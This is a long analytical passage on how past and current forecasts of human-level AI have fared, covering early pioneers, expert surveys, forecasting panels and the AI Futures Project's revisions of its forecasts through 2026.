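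Minsky may never have made the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said his view at the time was closer to that of his colleague John McCarthy, who had remarked that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, a range so wide that almost nothing could refute it.

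The mathematician I. J. Good left a clearer record of changing his mind. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that such a machine would cause an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved that date to 1994, give or take ten years. Camping had to change his prediction because its date had passed, but Good postponed his by 16 years when the original date was still eight years away.

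### When the hype happened

From the histories and original papers he read, Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. He finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that, partly because they remembered the failed predictions. His findings don't support the common claim that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade since the field began.

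The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Researchers themselves came up with the phrase "AI winter", meaning a collapse of interest and funding, and used it in 1984 to warn colleagues against overselling.

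The early hype may have been less widespread than it looks. Most publications from those years did not predict how fast the field would move, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptical scientists had less reason to write about timing than optimists did. He also asked whether he would have seen through the optimism at the time. He expected little from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report compared AI to alchemy, but found its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. A reader in 1965 could therefore have doubted Simon's dates before any of them passed, because of weaknesses in AI's methods.

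### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study such predictions together. It uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

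Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. When someone gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He had to guess whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a date thirty years away or a range with its midpoint at fifteen.

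Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how far ahead each predicted date was. It was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 predictions they treated as expert and in 13 of the other 33. The distribution for the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like those for the expert and non-expert groups. A common explanation for predicting AI in about twenty years is that this is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that people should be far less certain of any AI date.

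The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how a person arrived at a prediction. One of its labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison because they gave reasons for some predictions and not for others.

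Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala argued that their wider conclusion still held, because experts disagreed widely, many of their predictions had failed, and people rarely become good at a task that gives them no feedback. Armstrong also redid the analysis by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. These figures can't show whether people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it or working on it makes them hopeful.

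The research group AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and some entries that were not about general AI. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 predictions that remained. The predicted dates were about as far ahead in predictions made before 2000 as in later ones, which fits the joke that AI is always a few decades away. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all with dates less than the median of 30 years ahead. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent.

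By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of these 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The predictions are therefore not independent, and some of the clustering may reflect what those futurists believed rather than a general habit of forecasters.

Most of the predictions have also not failed yet. The median predicted date was 2030 both before and after the cleaning. A prediction made in 1970 for 1990 and one made in 2010 for 2030 both look 20 years ahead, but only the first date has passed. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, many of the people in this collection will have been right, even though they made the same kind of guess as those who were wrong.

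### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Hippolytus predicted that the world would end in three centuries, so nobody in his congregation would live to see it. Critics accuse AI forecasters, by contrast, of choosing dates just early enough for AI to save them from dying.

The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* recounts that Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she compared the dates they had predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched. Maes did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. He collected predictions himself and found that about half of the forecasters expected a superhuman AI by the time they turned 100.

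Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If forecasters did have this tendency, older ones should also predict shorter waits than younger ones, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

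These results count against the idea that forecasters aim for the last years of their lives. They bear less on Kelly's actual claim, which was only that most hopeful predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime. But a date twenty years away falls within the expected lifetime of almost anyone under sixty, whatever they hope for. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for mind uploading, because uploading would save the forecaster's life directly and human-level AI might not.

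### Predictions that came due by 2026

Elon Musk has given several versions of one prediction. In March 2024 he posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and probably smarter than all humans combined by 2029 (*Elon Musk*, 2024, in the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer). A month later he told the fund manager Nicolai Tangen that AI would be smarter than any single human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes another answer from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which would allow until April 2026.

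All these dates except 2029 have passed. Musk gave no test for "smarter", and at the end of 2025 AI systems were better than any person at some tasks and worse than ordinary office workers at others. His prediction was wrong on the natural reading, that an AI would be at least as capable as the cleverest person at nearly everything.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more measurable prediction in March 2025. He said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year (Fore 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). He did not specify whose code he meant, and nobody counts all the code in the world, so Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gave him the benefit of the doubt and considered only his own company. Seven months after the prediction, it concluded that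 AI was still writing less than 90 percent of code even at Anthropic.

Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Cherny was describing his own product, but if he was right, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code came true at Anthropic a few months late, and his prediction that it would write "essentially all" code came true there about two months early. The 90 percent prediction had not come true for the whole software industry by its deadline.

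The same month, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do, a period that ends in January 2027. He was not simply moving the old date, because this milestone is harder: engineers also decide what to build and check that it works.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast of the general trend, but it is several times longer than the three to six months he gave for the code prediction.

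One well-known successful prediction concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. A Google DeepMind system did so at the 2025 contest, the last before the deadline, by solving five of the six problems for 35 out of 42 points. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, counts this as a hit for Yudkowsky.

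Yudkowsky had put the chance at only "at least 16%" and Christiano at about 8%, so both thought it unlikely. Yudkowsky deserves more credit because he gave the actual outcome twice the probability, but AI progress in mathematics was faster than either expected.

The same scorecard marks the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrong for saying in 2016 that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", citing a rise in the number of US radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That rise counts heavily against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which is what he predicted.

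### What lists of failures leave out

A list of lapsed dates can contain only dates that were too early. If the event comes sooner than a forecaster expected, the date never lapses, and a forecaster who says the event will never happen gives no date. The list therefore can't show whether forecasters are generally too optimistic about the speed of AI, because it leaves out everyone who was too pessimistic.

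The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers could not translate between human languages because translation requires intuition. People now use machine translation every day, so he was wrong, but his prediction had no date. Ajeya Cotra's forecast may turn out to be too late. According to *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the 2020 report by Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. A later post on the blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". That judgement comes decades before the date and could change if progress stalls.

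Some compilers also look only for failures. The website AGIRecord lists Simon and Newell's chess prediction with a section headed "Why it is considered incorrect", which would not fit a prediction that came true. AI Forecast Ledger does record successes, but it selects "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had graded five and marked one as correct, which is very weak evidence about quieter forecasters.

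Public statements are a skewed sample even before anyone collects them. AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents gave dates about a decade later. People with a surprising view have more reason to announce it, and journalists have more reason to print it.

Graders can also disagree widely about vague predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, while the software engineer Dan Luu checked the same list and arrived at 7 percent. The score depends largely on how generously the grader treats predictions that came partly true. Neal Chase exploited this leeway when he counted the World Trade Center bomb as a success.

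Luu's wider results show that selection doesn't explain all the failures. To avoid picking known failures, Luu took futurists from a Wikipedia list, and all of them had poor records or made predictions too vague to score. Kurzweil also postponed his dates, as critics say AI forecasters do. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had changed the date to 2029, so over 15 years the predicted date had moved 18 years later. The forecasters who did better knew one field deeply and learned from their mistakes, though Luu chose them from memory and warns that this could have biased the comparison.

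### Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year

Some of Yudkowsky's own predicted dates have passed. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that "the most realistic estimate" for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He also wore a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" to a science fiction convention.

By 2021, Yudkowsky had stopped giving years for his AI predictions. He wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that he considered naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity".

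Augustine refused to calculate the date of the end because he thought nobody could know it. Yudkowsky gives a more specific reason for not dating AGI. He argues that the computing power available to researchers rises every year, while the amount they would need to build AGI falls as they learn more about how to do it. AGI becomes possible when the two amounts meet, but people can plot only the first, so nobody can predict when that will happen. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and expected strong AI when supercomputers reached that speed, around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec could not have worked out from the brain's speed when researchers would know what to do with the hardware.

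This is a good argument against precise dates, but it doesn't rule out rough ones. Yudkowsky admits that his behaviour suggests a median "well before 2050", and according to Alexander he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. An imaginary opponent in the essay points out that Yudkowsky's approach would have led him to tell Moravec in 1988 that 2010 was too late. Yudkowsky says he gives this objection some weight.

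Yudkowsky mainly argued that Cotra's report put AGI too late, and opinion has since moved toward earlier dates. But he also wrote that scaling up the GPT design of the time would probably level off at not much better than GPT-4. Alexander later found that Cotra's assumptions about the value of larger models had mostly held up and that her challengers were mostly wrong. Yudkowsky could reply that companies have added new training methods since 2021, so nobody has run exactly the test he described. Even so, his claim about GPT could be proved wrong within a few years, while his forecast of AGI "well before 2050" could take decades to fail.

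## Surveys and forecasting panels: which way the errors ran

Survey organisers choose the event and ask everyone in a defined group the same question, instead of waiting for someone like Simon or Musk to volunteer a date. The group includes people who expect little from AI and would never have published a prediction, so the predicted dates can turn out too late as well as too early.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

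AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The surveys' main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science will continue without a major disruption, so their forecasts would not apply if a world war disrupted it.

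AI Impacts combines the answers by fitting a curve to each respondent's probabilities and averaging the curves. The table gives the year the averaged curve reaches 50 percent.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the date from the 2016 survey and a preliminary date of 2059 from the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the date from the 2023 survey and uses 2060 as the 2022 figure.

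The date by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance stayed almost the same for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between August 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If human-level AI were always the same number of years away, as the joke has it, researchers in 2022 would have named 2067. The 2023 revision was not a response to a failed prediction, because the old date was still nearly four decades away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reported an earlier poll, had put the even chance at around 2040 to 2050. Its respondents and wording differed, so the comparison is loose, but expert forecasts have clearly not just moved steadily later.

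Some of the change in 2023 could reflect who answered. AI Impacts recruited from six venues that year, up from two in 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of about 15 percent for 2023 and compares it with 4 percent for another large survey of AI researchers. People who think about AI timelines may have been more likely to reply, though the organisers tried to limit this by leaving the subject out of their invitations.

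AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in 2026, under a title that ends with the words "sooner than we thought".

### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task, as HLMI requires, can also do every occupation. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI.

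Researchers gave very different answers to the two questions. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, they gave an even chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI. In the 2022 survey, the date for full automation was 2164. The gap was already there in the first survey, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median wait of 100 years for full automation. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not what companies will have bought. Perhaps people think of mental puzzles when they read "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "any occupation".

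The form of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance within a fixed number of years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but people given fixed years produced later forecasts on average.

A forecast that can move by decades when the question is reworded is a poor basis for a precise date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes pooling the answers on HLMI and full automation and showing the full range of responses, which would make the headline date later and much less precise. But wording can't explain why the HLMI date came 13 years closer and the full automation date 48 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because the questions stayed mostly the same. The surveys are better evidence about which way opinion moved than about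 when AI will arrive.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that track the beliefs of experts and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Of the experts, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were on the research staff of policy think tanks.

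LEAP's definition of AGI is much more exact than most. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. Because people might still argue over whether a system had passed, the question is decided by whether most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists.

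The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065.

The year 2050 is therefore not when the experts think AGI becomes more likely than not. It leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying through gives an overall chance of about 0.8 × 50 = 40 percent by 2050 and 0.8 × 75 = 60 percent by 2065, so the even chance falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians for the two questions need not come from the same people.)

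Other groups gave much earlier dates. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033 as of February 2026, though they had once put that date 50 years away. Metaculus defines AGI differently, with four conditions, which may account for part of the gap.

In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These rises can't come from a change in who answered, but they are small. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered theirs by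 more than a point.

LEAP has also had trouble with wording. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the claim. But an expert certain of moderate progress who expected 23 percent of panelists to judge it rapid would also have answered 23 percent. The institute corrected the report after critics objected, according to a note on *Introducing LEAP*.

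### Short-range forecasts that have come due

Most of the AGI dates are decades away, but LEAP also includes questions about events close enough to score. Many of these questions are about results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains competitive programming problems.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then has an AI system attempt the same tasks. The system succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system an 80 percent chance of success. A three-hour horizon means the system would usually manage tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the system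 itself may finish them in minutes.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panelist, scored his own and other people's forecasts that October. The table combines results from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) with the institute's figures for the time horizon and the experts' forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro.

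| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Public: 3 hours; experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
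| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

All of these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress or were on course to do so. On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI reached the level the experts had forecast for 2030 five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

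Todd writes that AI reached the expected time horizon of three hours in April, but the Forecasting Research Institute dates METR's result to 8 May. By then, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had passed the public's forecast and was about twenty minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year remaining. The best horizon had been only an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on course.

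The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed when AI would be able to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd gives their median as about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. *KI bezwingt die Mathematik*, in the German science magazine Spektrum, soon asked which problem would be solved next. On 20 November, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI systems and mathematicians using them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van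 Erven, 2026), a draft statement by Dutch academics, predicts that people will remember 2026 as the year "in which mathematics changed".

LEAP's panelists were closer, but most still thought it unlikely to happen soon. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2030. Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027. The experts also disagreed widely about the longer run. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent.

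The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 20 percent gets 0.8² = 0.64, one who said 7 percent gets about 0.86, and one who knew nothing and said 50 percent gets 0.25. One bad score does not prove that 20 percent was unreasonable in 2025, since events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five.

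The other misses strengthen the case less than they seem to, because they are closer to one large error than to three separate ones. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and Navier–Stokes all depend on how quickly AI reasoning improves, so a panel that is wrong about that will be wrong about all three.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd says his own forecasts were wrong because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He predicted progress about halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued.

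Todd had also wrongly expected similar improvements to add the same number of points to a benchmark score each time. He came to think in ratios instead. If each improvement doubles the score, a model that goes from 2 percent to 4 percent will next reach 8, then 16, then 32. The doubling has to stop before 100 percent, but while scores are low, forecasts that add a fixed number of points will fall far short.

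Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and he chose which forecasts to review. He does report his failures, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high. He also finds that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that adding up to a year to their six-month predictions would have worked well.

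Some forecasters did better in 2025 than the ones Todd describes. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on company revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030, far earlier than the academics' date. The size of the error evidently differs between groups of forecasters, and people who expected fast progress were closer.

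Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later, with the second group very slightly ahead. This gives little reason to put more trust in the people with early AGI dates. Scoring benchmark forecasts does little to settle disagreements about those dates, because two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still be decades apart on AGI if one expects high scores to lead quickly to automated research and the other does not.

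### How far the contrast with end-dates goes

AI reached several milestones long before most respondents to these surveys expected. None of the ends of the world predicted over the preceding two thousand years happened. Anyone who discounts AI dates because the old dates always failed has to explain why so many recent AI forecasts were too late. The researchers surveyed also had not announced an imminent event and then postponed it, which is the habit that made Camping unreliable.

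The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a process can run ahead of schedule on every intermediate measure and still never reach the predicted endpoint. In 1987, the world's population was still ahead of the schedule set by von Foerster's equation, long after growth had begun to slow. The useful question then was whether more food and wealth still led to more children, just as the useful question for AI is whether better scores lead to changes in the economy.

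Todd reports that AI had not greatly changed output or employment by October 2026. Most forecasters expected this, and Todd himself had written that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", so it was not a failed prediction. The AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected, which shows that customers find the systems worth paying for, but revenue of $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world output.

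A forecast of quiet years followed by upheaval is hard to test during the quiet years, because the same economic statistics would fit a forecast in which the upheaval never comes. The difference between the two in the meantime is whether AI systems are becoming able to do whole jobs, which benchmarks measure badly.

Mathematics and programming suit AI unusually well, because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. During training, a system can attempt millions of such problems and learn from the ones it solves. No program can check whether a research report has picked out the right finding. The milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast may therefore be concentrated in the fields where it learns most easily, and forecasters who extend the pattern to all office work are assuming that it also holds where answers can't be checked this way.

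But most researchers had also expected AI to struggle longest with mathematics. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea, but the gap turned out to be small. Anyone who now expects a similar gap between solving open problems in mathematics and exercising everyday professional judgement could be making the same mistake.

### Predictions of transformation still open

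The forecasts that matter most for comparison with end-dates have not yet come due.

| Who | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 |
| Median LEAP expert | White-collar employment has grown by 2% | 2030 |
| Average LEAP expert | 70% chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity | 2040 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Even chance of HLMI | 2047 |
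| Median LEAP expert | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Even chance of full automation of labour | 2116 |

The first two are milestones on the way, and the forecast of 2 percent growth in white-collar employment implies no upheaval by then. The 70 percent for 2040 is the sum of the probabilities the experts gave to levels 8, 9 and 10 on Silver's scale, and people could argue for years over whether AI had reached level 8.

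Even under a rapid-progress scenario, LEAP's median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10 percent a year in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Ten percent is a third of the rate Davidson calls explosive. The panel gave its AGI dates in April and May 2026, before AI solved Navier–Stokes or proved the Riemann hypothesis, so its next answers will show how much those results changed the experts' minds.

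Some predictions can be checked much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review with nine predictions for the following twelve months, the last of which is, in full, "AGI 2027".

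Benaich grades his predictions every year. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), he scored the previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, because the report doesn't define AGI. Under LEAP's definition, it would be a bold claim that could clearly fail. As it stands, Benaich can decide what it meant when he grades it in the autumn of 2027.

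## A revision record: the AI 2027 authors' forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

Unlike Benaich, who gave no definition or probability for "AGI 2027", the AI Futures Project publishes both, and it has revised its dates repeatedly since it released *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, worked on OpenAI's policy team until he broke with the company in 2024. Eli Lifland, its other main forecaster, ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND. Most of their dates have not yet arrived, so their record shows how AI forecasts change before the predicted dates.

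### The milestones

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. The definitions below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and later updates.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI that does as much as an AI company's programmers would if all were as good as the best of them, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each |
| Automated coder | AI so useful for programming that the company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it |
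| Superhuman AI researcher | AI that the company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first three concern only the work of building AI. When the forecasters do say AGI, they mean top-expert-dominating AI.

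### The record

Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 two months before *AI 2027* came out. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post for the launch, Scott Alexander wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because the date "would be annoying to change". Lifland likewise said in *50*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile" fast case, meaning that only about one future in five would go faster.

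The table gives the main revisions. Except for the December 2025 entry, the dates are the forecasters' own medians, adjusted for what they think their model leaves out.

| When | Milestone | Whose forecast | Old date | New date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | An argument about the gaps between good benchmark scores and real work |
| July 2025 | AGI | Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
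| August to November 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| November 2025 | AGI | Lifland | 2033 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | The model, with Lifland's estimates | January 2027 | December 2031 | Mostly changes in how the model worked |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster progress in programming |
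| April 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | The same |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Similar answers from three methods |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | New methods, with an allowance for the model's errors |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | About the end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

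The 2025 entries for the two men come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists their medians back to 2018 and identifies where they had to guess. Both once expected a much longer wait. Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast implied a median around 2070, and Lifland's 2021 median was 2060.

### The runaway curve in the first model

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates, partly because the model behind *AI 2027* had mistakes. In the middle of that year, a computational physicist reviewed the model's code and published a long critique.

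The model extrapolated METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can manage. In one version, given roughly 40 percent of the weight, the horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times therefore add up to 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Like von Foerster's population, the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, whatever its starting value. Somebody tested this by changing the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times less. The model still made 2026 the most likely year for a superhuman coder, and its median moved only to 2035.

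The argument for a curve of this kind is that an AI that can beat people at tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend has to climb to infinity at some point. But that doesn't establish when, or support a figure of 10 percent rather than 5 or 20. The critic's strongest complaint was that the forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10 percent figure, one of the most influential numbers in the model.

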